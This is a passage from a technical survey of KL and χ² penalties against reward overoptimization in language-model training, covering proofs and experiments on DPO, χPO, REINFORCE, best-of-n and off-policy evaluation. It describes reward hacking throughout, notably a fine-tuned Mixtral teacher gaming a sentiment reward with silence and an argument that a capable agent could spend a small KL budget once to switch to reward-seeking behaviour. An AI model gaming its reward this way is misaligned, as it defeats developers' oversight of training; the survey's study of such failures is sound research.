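*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward unbounded and changes the divergence instead. It assumes that the probability of a reward larger than t in size is at most 2e^(−(t/K)^θ) for some scale K, where θ = 2 gives Gaussian-like tails and θ below 1 gives heavy ones. A limit on a Rényi divergence of order above 1 then keeps the average proxy reward finite, because Hölder's inequality requires a finite moment of the reward rather than a finite average of its exponential. The reward in the table has heavier tails than this assumption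 allows, but its variance is 0.75, so by the earlier χ² bound any policy that gains 15 must have a χ² of at least 300.

Capping the importance weights, as a quantilizer does, also rules out the policies in the table, but it does not make strong optimization useful. A policy that returns only responses above a high proxy threshold is a quantilizer with a very small q. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, such a policy earns no more true reward than the reference in the limit as the threshold rises.

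### A response missing from the data

Huang, Zhan and colleagues construct a case with rewards between 0 and 1, so heavy tails play no part. There is one prompt with four possible responses, and the learner knows that the true reward is either r₁ or r₂:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward under r₁ | Reward under r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a₁ | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| a₂ | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
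| a₃ | (n − 2)/(2n) | 0 | 0 |

The true reward is r₁, and the learner has n comparisons between pairs of responses drawn from the reference. When n is large, about 13.5% of datasets contain neither a₁ nor a₂. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may choose r₂. It cannot identify a₁ as the best response, but it could do reasonably well by always answering a₀, which has a coverage coefficient of only 2.

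DPO, fitted to r₂, multiplies the probability of a₀ by e^(1/(2β)) and that of the worthless a₂ by e^(1/β), before rescaling. This makes a₂ more likely than a₀ when β is below 1/(2 log n), which is 0.072 for n = 1,000. At β = 0.05, the DPO policy chooses a₂ 96% of the time and its average reward is 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference and 0.5 for always choosing a₀. Both responses that appeared in the data, a₀ and a₃, become less likely. Huang, Zhan and colleagues point out that researchers have also seen DPO lower the probability of both preferred and rejected responses in practice.

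DPO does not fail on this example for every β. With β = 1/log n, it loses only about 1/√n relative to always answering a₀, which is the rate the χPO theorem guarantees. The proof that covers every β adds a second, equally common prompt, where a₀ earns a small reward of log 2/(2 log n) and the other responses earn nothing. DPO needs a small β to respond to such a small difference in reward. If β is at least 1/(2 log n), DPO answers a₀ on this prompt at most two thirds of the time, so its average loss over both prompts is at least log 2/(12 log n). If β is smaller, DPO favours a₂ on the original prompt.

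χPO handles both prompts because its weights grow only about linearly with reward once they exceed 1. It can use a β small enough to notice the small reward without giving much probability to a₂. The table gives each method's loss relative to always answering a₀, in the unlucky case where the learner has chosen r₂.

| Comparisons | DPO with its best β | χPO with β = 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.010 |
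| 1 million | 0.006 | 0.00006 |

DPO's loss still goes to zero, but the number of comparisons it needs to reach a target loss ε grows exponentially in 1/ε. For χPO, the number grows with 1/ε². Some researchers have proposed adding a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO as a form of pessimism. This does not help here, because the term has the same value for the policies fitted to r₁ and r₂ and so cannot favor one over the other.

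The construction depends on an unlucky dataset, a tie broken the wrong way and a learner that uses a single reward function. A learner with a KL penalty could avoid the failure by giving each response the lower of its two possible rewards. Both a₁ and a₂ would then score 0, and the learner would favour a₀ at any β. The KL penalty fails here because it is the only protection against a mistaken reward, and it grows too slowly to keep a policy from relying on an unlabelled response.

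### A reference that only imitates the trusted policy

Even a perfect reward estimate on the labelled data would not help if the reference policy were the weak point. If an imitator gives a tiny probability to something the trusted person never does, a policy can have a small KL divergence from the imitator but an infinite one from the person. Cohen and colleagues prove this in two lines, and their main theorem concerns how much a capable agent could gain from it.

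The theorem's ideal imitator gives every computer program that could be generating the trusted people's behaviour an initial weight of 2^(−length), with length in bits, and updates the weights as it sees more behaviour. Any program that predicts people well can be modified to act to obtain nearly the maximum reward once some new event E happens. The modified program is longer by Δ bits, which cover a description of E, a description of the reward, a search procedure and a number encoding the target reward. The two programs make identical predictions until E occurs, so data from before E cannot lower the modified program's weight relative to the original's.

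When E occurs, the imitator therefore still assigns a probability of at least 2^(−Δ) to programs that now seek reward. Switching to this behaviour adds on the order of Δ bits to a policy's KL divergence, and it adds them only once, however long the behaviour continues. The agent in the earlier example, which wrote 50,000 tokens at 0.005 nats each, had a total KL of 250 nats. That would allow for about 360 bits of description.

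A stricter divergence does not solve this problem. If the agent acts without receiving further observations, as in a single response, the imitator assigns every reward-seeking sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the new policy does. This means no importance weight exceeds 2^Δ, so even a limit on D_∞ would allow the switch. Cohen and colleagues find total variation worse. Under a total variation limit, only actions that maximise the imperfect reward become more likely, even when the reference is the trusted policy itself.

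More data from trusted people helps very little. It covers simple events that have already happened, but new ones keep occurring. The complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unfamiliar road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem concerns an imitator that nobody can build and an agent that can find near-optimal strategies, and it assumes that near-maximal reward is dangerous. To test part of the argument on a real model, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned Mixtral, an open-weight language model, to play a teacher talking to a student. The original Mixtral was the reference policy and also played the student. The reward was a sentiment classifier's rating of how positive the student's replies were. The fine-tuned policy's design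 limited its KL divergence from the reference to 10 or 20 nats over a whole 256-token episode.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then gave empty replies too, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. The teacher used most of its KL budget on the first few empty replies. After that, the reference policy also predicted empty replies, so continuing added little divergence. The policies with 10 nats did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's transcripts in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat policy and 85% with the 10-nat policy.

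Cohen and colleagues argue that the 10-nat policies must be more than 10 nats from real human conversation, because e¹⁰ is about 22,000 and they find it implausible that even one in 22,000 training conversations has a teacher who keeps replying with silence. This is an estimate rather than a measurement. The experiment also does not test whether near-optimal strategies are simple in general, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. It does show how a policy can use a modest KL budget once and then behave differently for the rest of an episode. When episodes were longer but the total budget was the same, silence was about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the average KL per token was lower.

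The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator, which keeps a set of models that remain plausible given the data and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 1%, 0.1% and 0, an imitator that averages them gives it about 0.4%, while the cautious imitator gives it 0. As long as the set includes the true model of the trusted policy, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted policy does. Importance weights measured from the imitator are then at least as large as those measured from the trusted policy, so a limit on KL divergence from the imitator implies the same limit on KL divergence from the trusted policy.

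These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the models disagree completely, it always asks. An earlier theorem shows that requests for help become rare over time, but nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for language models. An ensemble of models might work as an approximation, though Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic.

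### Losing the best response while reward rises

Training can also stall when the reference policy is good and the reward is the true one. For every ε up to 1/64, Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct such a problem in which REINFORCE needs a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε to reach and stay within ε of the best possible reward. The result holds for exact gradients, a KL penalty of any strength, and a learning rate of at most 1/5.

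A small example shows the mechanism. The best response has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of 1/6. A slightly worse one has a reward of 0.98 and a probability of 2/3, and a million worthless responses share the remaining 1/6. The policy stores a separate score for each response, and REINFORCE changes that score in proportion to

π(y)·(r(y) − J(π)).

The factor π(y) favours responses that are already common. The slightly worse response starts out four times as likely as the best one, so its score rises faster, and its growing share lowers the probabilities of all the others. Without a penalty, average reward rises steadily from 0.82 to 0.98 while the probability of the best response falls from 1/6 to about 2 × 10⁻¹³. At that probability, the best response's score hardly changes, and recovery would take more than 10¹⁵ steps at a learning rate of 0.2. Best-of-26 sampling from the reference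 would return the best response 99% of the time.

A KL penalty reduces the collapse without preventing it, because the penalty's gradient contains the same factor π(y). The optimum can give the best response about 90% of the time only if β is no larger than about 0.0056. Even at that β, the probability of the best response falls below one in 10,000 before it recovers. A much stronger penalty would keep the best response from disappearing, but the optimum would then stay close to the reference.

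The policy has lost the ability to improve further, but its divergence from the reference does not show this. At the low point without a penalty, no importance weight exceeds 1.5, so KL, D_2 and D_∞ are all at most 0.41 nats. Only the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), is large, at 9.5 nats, because it grows when formerly common outputs become rare. The bounds on performance remain correct, since true performance has risen, but they do not measure the ability to improve further.

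### Resetting the reference

Resetting the reference after each stage of training, the remedy from Huang, Jiang and colleagues that some developers already use, prevents this collapse because a strong penalty keeps each stage's target close enough for gradient steps to reach reliably. If every stage finds its exact optimum, the policy after T stages is proportional to

π_ref(y)·e^(T·r(y)/β),

where π_ref is still the original reference. In the example, 180 stages with β = 1 lead to the same policy as a single exact optimization with β = 1/180. Only the route differs. Along the staged route, both the average reward and the probability of the best response rise at every stage.

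Real training only approximates each optimum. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that the method still works if the KL between each new policy and its target is small enough. For most prompts, the probability of an optimal response then never falls below half its original value. But if the original policy gives an optimal response one time in six, reaching a loss of 0.01 with β = 1 takes about 250 stages, each within roughly 6 × 10⁻⁹ nats of its target. Their complete guarantees, which count the gradient steps, cover only policies that produce one response per prompt and in which training adjusts a linear layer on top of fixed features.

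Resetting the reference policy between stages makes it easy to underestimate the distance from the original policy. If each stage has a D_∞ of at most 2 nats from the one before, no response becomes more than 7.4 times as likely in a single stage. Over five stages, the limits add up to 10 nats, and a response can become e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as it was originally. Similarly, with rewards between 0 and 1, five exact stages at β = 0.5 produce the same policy as a single run at β = 0.1. If the reward is only a proxy, true performance can then fall by as much as 0.99, compared with 0.46 after one stage at β = 0.5.

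The KL divergence between a final policy and the original can exceed the sum of the divergences at each stage, because KL does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose one stage raises a response's probability from 10⁻⁹ to 1%, a KL of 0.15 nats, and the next raises it from 1% to 50%, a KL of 1.6 nats. The final policy is 9.7 nats from the original, more than five times the sum. If the original probability is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the two stages have KLs of 2.2 and 1.6 nats, but the final policy is 114 nats from the original. Therefore, no formula that uses only the KL of each stage can bound the KL from the original policy.

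The theory of resets does not supply such a limit either, since it is meant to let the policy move far. The theorem for one simplified version of PPO, a widely used training algorithm, allows a response to become up to e⁸ times as likely in each stage, which allows up to 2,000 nats over 250 stages. A developer who resets the reference but wants to use data or reward labels from the original policy has to keep a copy of that policy and compute the importance weights from it directly.

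## Experiments in which the true reward is known

The constructed cases prove that a KL penalty can fail, but ordinary training may never produce policies like the ones in those cases. Testing whether it does requires the true reward of every response that optimization might find, including very strange ones, and people cannot grade that many. Most experiments on language models therefore use scores from a large "gold" reward model in place of the true reward. The experimenters fit a smaller proxy, optimize a policy against it, and score the policy's responses with the gold model. Other experiments use simulators with a known objective, or questions whose answers a program can check.

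### How gold reward changes with distance

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton set the pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. Writing d for √KL, they found that two formulas fit the gain in gold reward over the reference policy:

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n;
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

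The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Close to the reference, the best-of-n curve rises in proportion to √KL, like the σ√(2KL) ceiling on gains, then peaks and falls. If the formula still holds at large enough KL, best-of-n returns to the reference's true reward at four times the KL of its peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization, so a KL budget tuned for one method does not carry over to the other.

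Gao and his co-authors also tested the KL penalty. It increased the proxy reward reached at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold reward at that KL. The penalty therefore acted much like stopping training early, although they warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

### More comparisons raise the peak slowly

Gao and his co-authors also varied the number of preference comparisons but found no simple law for its effect. Aouad and colleagues looked for one, guided by their theorem that the best possible gain grows roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

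Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia as the gold model and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. The reference policy, another Qwen3 model, wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts that users had sent to a public chatbot-comparison site. They paired these responses into 300,000 comparisons, which the gold model labelled. For testing, the reference policy wrote 8,192 responses to each of 128 other prompts. They then ran best-of-n with each proxy for n up to 8,192, at which point the best-of-n policy is 8.0 nats from the reference, and recorded the highest average gold reward over all values of n.

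They trained ten proxies of each kind on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and fitted four curves to the peaks. The table gives R², the share of the variation between peaks that each curve explains, for four of their ten settings. "Tilted" means that they reweighted the responses by e^(r̂/β), as the optimum under a KL penalty does, instead of best-of-n.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
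|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Exact | Tilted | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, so each further comparison adds less. They hardly distinguish √(log M) from log M, because log M only doubles across the whole range, from 6.4 to 12.6, and over a doubling the square root is almost a straight line. With exact labels, statistical tests favour √(log M) for the two larger proxies, but not for the smallest. With noisy labels, about a third of which were the opposite of the exact ones, log M fits the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M) does.

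The larger datasets also had more prompts and allowed more training steps. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Each training step used 600 comparisons, so the proxy trained for one step on the smallest dataset and 500 on the largest. A developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts might see a different curve.

The theorem implies that the KL budget should grow as log M. The fits support this only indirectly, because they test the peak's height, not its location. Finding the peak also required the gold scores, which a real developer does not have, so the measured gains are what someone could achieve by always stopping at the right n.

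The theorem assumes Gaussian rewards, but on four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the gold scores had longer lower tails than a Gaussian. The law seems to hold despite such departures. The experiment cannot test for failures that depend on very rare responses, because both methods choose among the same 8,192 samples. A response with a reference probability of 10⁻⁹ would almost certainly not be among them, but a trained policy could learn to produce it.

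### Action and occupancy penalties in four simulators

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies in five environments. Three were the traffic and insulin simulators and a chat model. The fourth was a simulated pandemic, where the policy sets lockdown levels and the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions. The fifth was a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. If the robot stands in a sprinkler, all the tomatoes look watered to it, and the proxy rewards it for this.

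Three of the reference policies imitate existing behaviour: a standard model of human driving, an insulin controller, and a mixture of real and hand-designed lockdown strategies. The reference policy in the grid is a good policy that acts at random 10% of the time.

A penalty on actions is simple to compute, but nobody can write down a formula for the ratio of two occupancy measures in a complex simulator. Laidlaw and colleagues estimated the ratio by training a second network to distinguish the trained policy's state-action pairs from the reference policy's. When that network is well trained, its output is the log of the ratio. They subtracted a penalty based on this output from the proxy reward and alternated between training the network and training the policy.

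The table shows true reward, where higher is better. Each entry is the median and standard deviation across five training runs, at the penalty strength that gave the most true reward. The occupancy penalties here compare both states and actions.

| Policy | Traffic, thousands | Pandemic | Insulin, thousands | Tomato grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.4 ± 3.5 | −29.6 ± 6.9 | −599 ± 1.6 | 2.35 ± 0.14 |
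| KL on actions | −1.33 ± 0.05 | −12.20 ± 0.06 | −73.4 ± 8.3 | 6.33 ± 0.11 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 ± 0.10 | −12.29 ± 0.05 | −74.8 ± 11.8 | 6.24 ± 0.09 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 ± 0.06 | −11.73 ± 0.19 | −48.9 ± 0.5 | 6.86 ± 0.17 |
| χ² on occupancy | −1.15 ± 0.05 | −11.17 ± 0.17 | −47.6 ± 0.6 | 9.17 ± 0.11 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 ± 0.11 | −2.65 ± 0.83 | −43.4 ± 0.8 | 8.54 ± 0.12 |

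Optimizing the proxy without a penalty led to very low true reward in every environment. The insulin results also match the theory that small differences accumulate. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 21 combinations of divergence and strength for the action penalty, and none beat the reference policy. Even the strongest KL penalty on actions ended at −88.6, well below the reference. The best occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the gain from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, action penalties again gave no clear improvement, and the χ² occupancy penalty in the table achieved only 11% of the possible gain. In traffic, both kinds of penalty worked.

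The choice between KL and χ² mattered less. The two did about equally well in all four simulators when the penalties were on actions, but χ² was ahead in every simulator with the occupancy penalties in the table. The gaps in traffic, the pandemic and insulin are roughly two to four standard errors, so they probably exceed the noise between runs, though the insulin gap is only about 5% of the gain over the reference. The tomato grid gap is far larger, although the full results include a KL strength that scored 7.32, compared with the 6.86 in the table.

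Laidlaw and colleagues also tried penalties that compare only the states that the policies visit, and KL and χ² ranked differently under these. In the pandemic simulator, KL scored −10.24 and χ² scored −10.68, a difference within the noise. In traffic, χ² scored −2.18, barely better than the reference. KL had a median of −1.34 there but a standard deviation of 22.6, so at least one run must have scored far worse.

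Imperfect training adds error to these results, as does noise between runs. In the tomato grid, the χ² occupancy policy scored 0.6 more than policies trained on the true reward, whose score should have been the upper limit. Training evidently misses the optimum by more than some of the differences in the table.

The penalty Laidlaw and colleagues implemented also differs from the χ² in their theorem. To keep training stable, they capped the penalty for any one state and action, and they discarded the largest and smallest 1% of values when estimating χ². This could discard the few very large weights that can make up nearly all of χ². The experiments therefore support using a penalty that grows quickly with the weight up to a limit, but they are not evidence for the theorem's guarantee.

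The researchers used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength. In the traffic environment, halving the best strength of the χ² occupancy penalty left the median true reward at −1.35 but raised the standard deviation to 30. Halving it again gave a median of −54, almost as bad as no penalty. A developer who sees only the proxy reward would have no direct warning of these changes.

All these penalties also need a reference policy worth staying near. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use the same family of simulators but study settings without one. They train a policy on the proxy, collect preferences between its runs and the reference's, use these to learn a correction to the proxy, then retrain and repeat. With simulated preferences, this matched or beat methods that learned a reward from scratch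 or corrected the proxy in other ways, and needed far fewer preferences. The reference's runs are used for comparison, but the reference does not limit how far the policy may move. Each round adds labels on the latest policy's behaviour.

### Penalty strength in the chat experiment

In the chat experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy with 1.4 billion parameters against a proxy reward model with 70 million, and used a gold model with 8 billion. Because the policy gives one response to each prompt, only the choice of divergence matters. The reference policy scored 16.37, and policies trained without a penalty scored 9.16.

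| Penalty strength | χ² | KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 14.05 ± 3.27 | 9.48 ± 1.02 |
| 0.0008 | 16.94 ± 0.07 | 8.84 ± 0.42 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 ± 0.08 | 14.22 ± 2.81 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 ± 0.11 | 12.73 ± 2.75 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 ± 0.11 | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| 0.08 | 16.43 ± 0.07 | 16.52 ± 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 ± 0.10 | 16.33 ± 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 16.13 ± 0.10 | 16.25 ± 0.13 |

At their best strengths, both penalties clearly beat the reference and avoid the collapse to 9.16. Their scores there, 16.94 for χ² and 16.81 for the other penalty, differ by about one standard error, which is too little to conclude that χ² reaches a higher peak. The strongest penalties should keep the policy almost at the reference, yet the policies trained with them scored 0.1 to 0.2 below it. So training or measurement can shift a score by as much as the difference between the two penalties' best scores.

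The two penalties differ more in the range of strengths that work. With the χ² penalty, the policy beat the reference at strengths from 0.0008 to 0.08, a hundredfold range. With the KL penalty, it did so only from 0.025 to 0.08, about a threefold range. This is consistent with how each penalty caps the importance weights. Cutting the KL penalty to a third of its strength cubes the cap, while cutting the χ² penalty to a hundredth raises the cap about a hundredfold at most.

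For this reason, a χ² penalty is easier to tune, but the additional safe strengths are all above the best one. A developer who starts with a very strong penalty and gradually weakens it will find a much wider safe range with χ² than with KL. One step below the best strength, however, both penalties fail abruptly, with medians of 14.05 for χ² and 12.73 for KL and large differences between runs.

### χPO against DPO on summaries

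Huang, Zhan and colleagues compared their method, χPO, with DPO on a dataset of Reddit posts and their summaries. The reference policy was a 1-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned to summarise. GPT-4o judged each policy's summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates in per cent, with standard errors over three runs. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
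|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

The methods are indistinguishable in the top row, which is the usual setting for DPO. Longer training or a smaller β hurts DPO badly, and every such difference in the table is far larger than the noise. With β at 0.005, DPO lost almost every comparison after four epochs, while χPO still won about half.

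These results resemble those of the chat experiment, even though χPO uses no separate reward model. The χ² term widens the range of settings that work but doesn't visibly raise the best result. Longer training can also hurt χPO, whose win rate at β = 0.05 fell by 8.5 points between one epoch and four.

Comparing the methods at equal β also favours χPO, because the same β restrains it more. Huang, Zhan and colleagues measured both policies' KL from the reference during training and found that χPO stayed much closer to it. Part of χPO's advantage in the lower rows may therefore come from staying closer to the reference. The table does not compare χPO and DPO policies at the same KL, which would be needed to separate this effect from the rest of χPO's advantage.

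### Best-of-n on questions with checkable answers

In most of their tests of InferenceTimePessimism, their alternative to best-of-n, Huang, Block and colleagues used the correctness of the final answer as the true reward instead of a gold model. They used about 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 512 harder ones from MATH, and about 200 college questions on mathematics and chemistry from MMLU. For each question they sampled about 20,000 responses from the reference policy and repeatedly drew subsets of up to 8,192 of them.

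They tried four existing reward models as proxies. The table shows the results on GSM8K for the smallest, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the largest, ArmoRM with 8 billion. The numbers are percentage changes in accuracy relative to the reference, with standard errors. Best-of-n uses n = 8,192, and InferenceTimePessimism ("Pessimism" in the table) uses the β that worked best.

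| Reference policy | OpenAssistant, best-of-n | OpenAssistant, Pessimism | ArmoRM, best-of-n | ArmoRM, Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-small | −3.1 ± 1.2 | 0.3 ± 0.9 | 5.9 ± 0.9 | 4.8 ± 0.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 0.9 ± 0.9 | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 ± 1.9 | 5.2 ± 1.3 | 30.5 ± 1.4 | 29.7 ± 1.2 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 ± 2.0 | 4.2 ± 1.8 | 63.7 ± 1.8 | 53.2 ± 1.8 |

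In the best-of-n columns, the KL is 8.0 nats and χ² is about 4,100 whichever reward model ranks the responses. Yet with Mistral-7B on GSM8K, accuracy fell by 12% with the OpenAssistant model and rose by 22%, 58% and 64% with the other three. A bound that uses only the divergence would be the same for all four reward models, so it could not predict these differences.

The bounds that also use the reward model's error do not help much at this distance. The error-transfer bound multiplies the root-mean-square error by 64 here, so on a scale from 0 to 1 it is vacuous once that error exceeds 0.016. In the worst case, the errors concentrate on the top-ranked responses, but when Huang, Block and colleagues plotted ArmoRM's scores for one GSM8K question, the highest-scoring wrong answer scored below the highest-scoring right one. A large enough n therefore always gives a right answer to that question.

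InferenceTimePessimism clearly helped with the weakest reward model. On GSM8K it turned a loss into a small gain, or at least no loss, for all four policies. With better reward models, there was little loss to prevent. Of 44 comparisons across the tasks, policies and reward models, only six differ by more than two combined standard errors. Five favour InferenceTimePessimism, all with the OpenAssistant reward model. The sixth is Mistral-7B with ArmoRM on GSM8K, where InferenceTimePessimism did about 10 percentage points worse. Both methods answered the same questions, so a paired analysis might detect smaller differences than these standard errors suggest.

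Tuning matters here too, because the researchers chose β by accuracy but left n at 8,192. They report that best-of-n does about as well when n is also well chosen. They attribute this to the right-or-wrong reward, since in theory a well-tuned best-of-n does nearly as well as any method can with such a reward. They expect a larger difference if graders also check the reasoning, but have not tested this. A trial on open-ended chat prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, was too small and noisy to distinguish the methods.

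As the theory predicts, the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism did not decline as n grew when β was well chosen. With a small β, accuracy dipped slightly because the program fell back on best-of-n whenever it rejected every response. A developer still has to choose β, but an overly large n does much less damage.

### Are the tails of reward models heavy?

Rare, extreme scores may have caused the OpenAssistant model's failure. Kwa and colleagues, whose theorem shows that heavy tails make a KL penalty useless, measured the tails of two open reward models. One is an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters, apparently the same one that failed, and the other is Starling, with 7 billion.

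Kwa and colleagues had the OpenAssistant and Starling reward models score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and had Starling also score 16,000 shorter texts written by a Llama chat model. The OpenAssistant model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues consider light tails more likely for Starling because the Llama texts are closer to what a real reference policy writes.

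A sample of 16,000 is unlikely to include responses that the reference gives once in a billion attempts, so Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scores highly, using a method developed to find prompts that break a model's safety training. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's own texts, but its log-probability was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the Llama model and would gain only about 0.02 in reward, far less than it could gain at the same KL by favouring high-scoring ordinary texts. The search found no way to get extreme reward at low KL divergence, though a better search might.

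These measurements make catastrophic Goodhart an unlikely explanation for the overoptimization in the experiments. Best-of-n still lost accuracy with the OpenAssistant model, despite its light-tailed reward, because of ordinary errors among the model's top-ranked answers. The theorem about independent errors depends on the tails of the error, but the measurements are of the reward. The error could in principle be heavy-tailed even when the reward is light-tailed, if the true reward cancels it out, although Kwa and colleagues consider this improbable.

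### The gold model as a proxy

A model's scores can serve as the true reward only while the policy stays where those scores are reliable. Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies directly on the true reward in all four simulators. They did not do so in the chat experiment, where a gold model's scores served as the true reward, because they found that enough optimization could also exploit that model.

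A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, suggests how far the gold scores can mislead. It compared the trained policies' responses with the reference's, using the best strength of each penalty. With χ², the five runs won between 52% and 54% of the comparisons. With KL, the median was 51.5%, but one run won only 12%. The gold scores of the KL runs have a standard deviation of 0.27, so no run can have scored more than about 0.7 below the average of the other four. If the two sets of figures describe the same runs, the gold model rated the failed policy close to the reference while GPT-4o-mini preferred the reference almost nine times out of ten, so at least one of them was badly wrong about that policy. One failure in five KL runs and none in five χ² runs is only weak evidence that χ² is more reliable, although it agrees with the wider range of χ² strengths that worked.

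Experiments with gold models also leave out the consistent errors of human annotators, who may, for example, prefer confident mistakes. More comparisons would then teach the proxy the same preference. In the experiments of Aouad and colleagues, the gold model itself labels the comparisons, so a proxy can be wrong only because it has too little data, too little capacity or noisy labels. Their finding that the peak grows with M therefore doesn't cover consistent annotator errors.

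The experimenters also chose conditions in which reward hacking would occur. Laidlaw and colleagues set up their simulators so that policies trained without a penalty would exploit the proxy, and their chat proxy was one-twentieth the size of the policy it scored. Researchers can use such experiments to compare remedies, but not to estimate how often a developer with a better reward model would need one. All the comparisons of χ² methods with standard ones also come from the researchers who proposed the χ² methods.

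All the language-model experiments score a single response to a single prompt, and their policies have 1 to 8 billion parameters. Penalties on occupancy beat penalties on actions only in the simulators, where the policies are small networks that choose doses, lockdown levels or driving speeds. The insulin simulator is the closest comparison to an agent that works over many turns, and no penalty on individual actions improved on the reference policy there at any strength.

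## Tests of off-policy evaluation on language models

Checking an off-policy estimate requires knowing the new policy's true performance, which ordinary logs don't contain because they record outcomes only for the logging policy's actions. According to *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026), researchers therefore usually test estimators on synthetic or partly synthetic problems. A few studies have used real language models and measured the new model's true performance by grading its outputs or running it on the actual task.

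Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, used only 500 prompts, each with seven existing responses. The reference policy used Phi-3's probabilities for these responses, rescaled to add up to 1, and the new policies mixed in Llama 3's probabilities. They estimated how often a policy's first choice matches the preferred response. Ordinary importance sampling had the largest error of the five estimators, however many responses each logged list contained. For lists of more than two, the best estimator weighted the set of responses and ignored their order. If a list contains all seven, every policy produces the same set, so all the weights are 1. This can't happen with free text, because nobody can list every possible response.

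### Weighted logs and new samples from chat models

A larger test, in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, used full responses to 4,961 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site. The reference policy was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The researchers compared it with four others:

- a "clone", which is the same model and prompt with a different random seed;
- the same model with a modified system prompt;
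- Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters;
- a policy that deliberately gives confusing, low-quality answers.

GPT-5 graded every response, and its grades, rescaled from 0 to 1, served as the true reward. GPT-4.1 nano, a judge about 16 times cheaper, also scored every response. The researchers calibrated this judge by fitting a curve that converts its scores into expected GPT-5 grades, using GPT-5's grades for 5% to 100% of the reference policy's responses.

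| Estimator | Responses it uses | Root-mean-square error | Pairs of policies in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised weights | Logged | 0.160 | 38% |
| Stabilised weights | Logged | 0.025 | 47% |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | Logged and new | 0.046 | 78% |
| Doubly robust, stabilised weights | Logged and new | 0.022 | 91% |
| Raw judge scores | New | 0.083 | 91% |
| Calibrated judge scores | New | 0.022 | 92% |
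| Calibrated, allowing for response length | New | 0.026 | 94% |

The figures are averages over 1,250 runs per estimator, with varying numbers of prompts and labels. The errors exclude the unhelpful policy, but the rankings include it. Four of the ten pairs contain that policy, so an estimator that ordered those four correctly and the other six at random would get 70% right on average. Both estimators that relied only on logged responses scored well below 70%.

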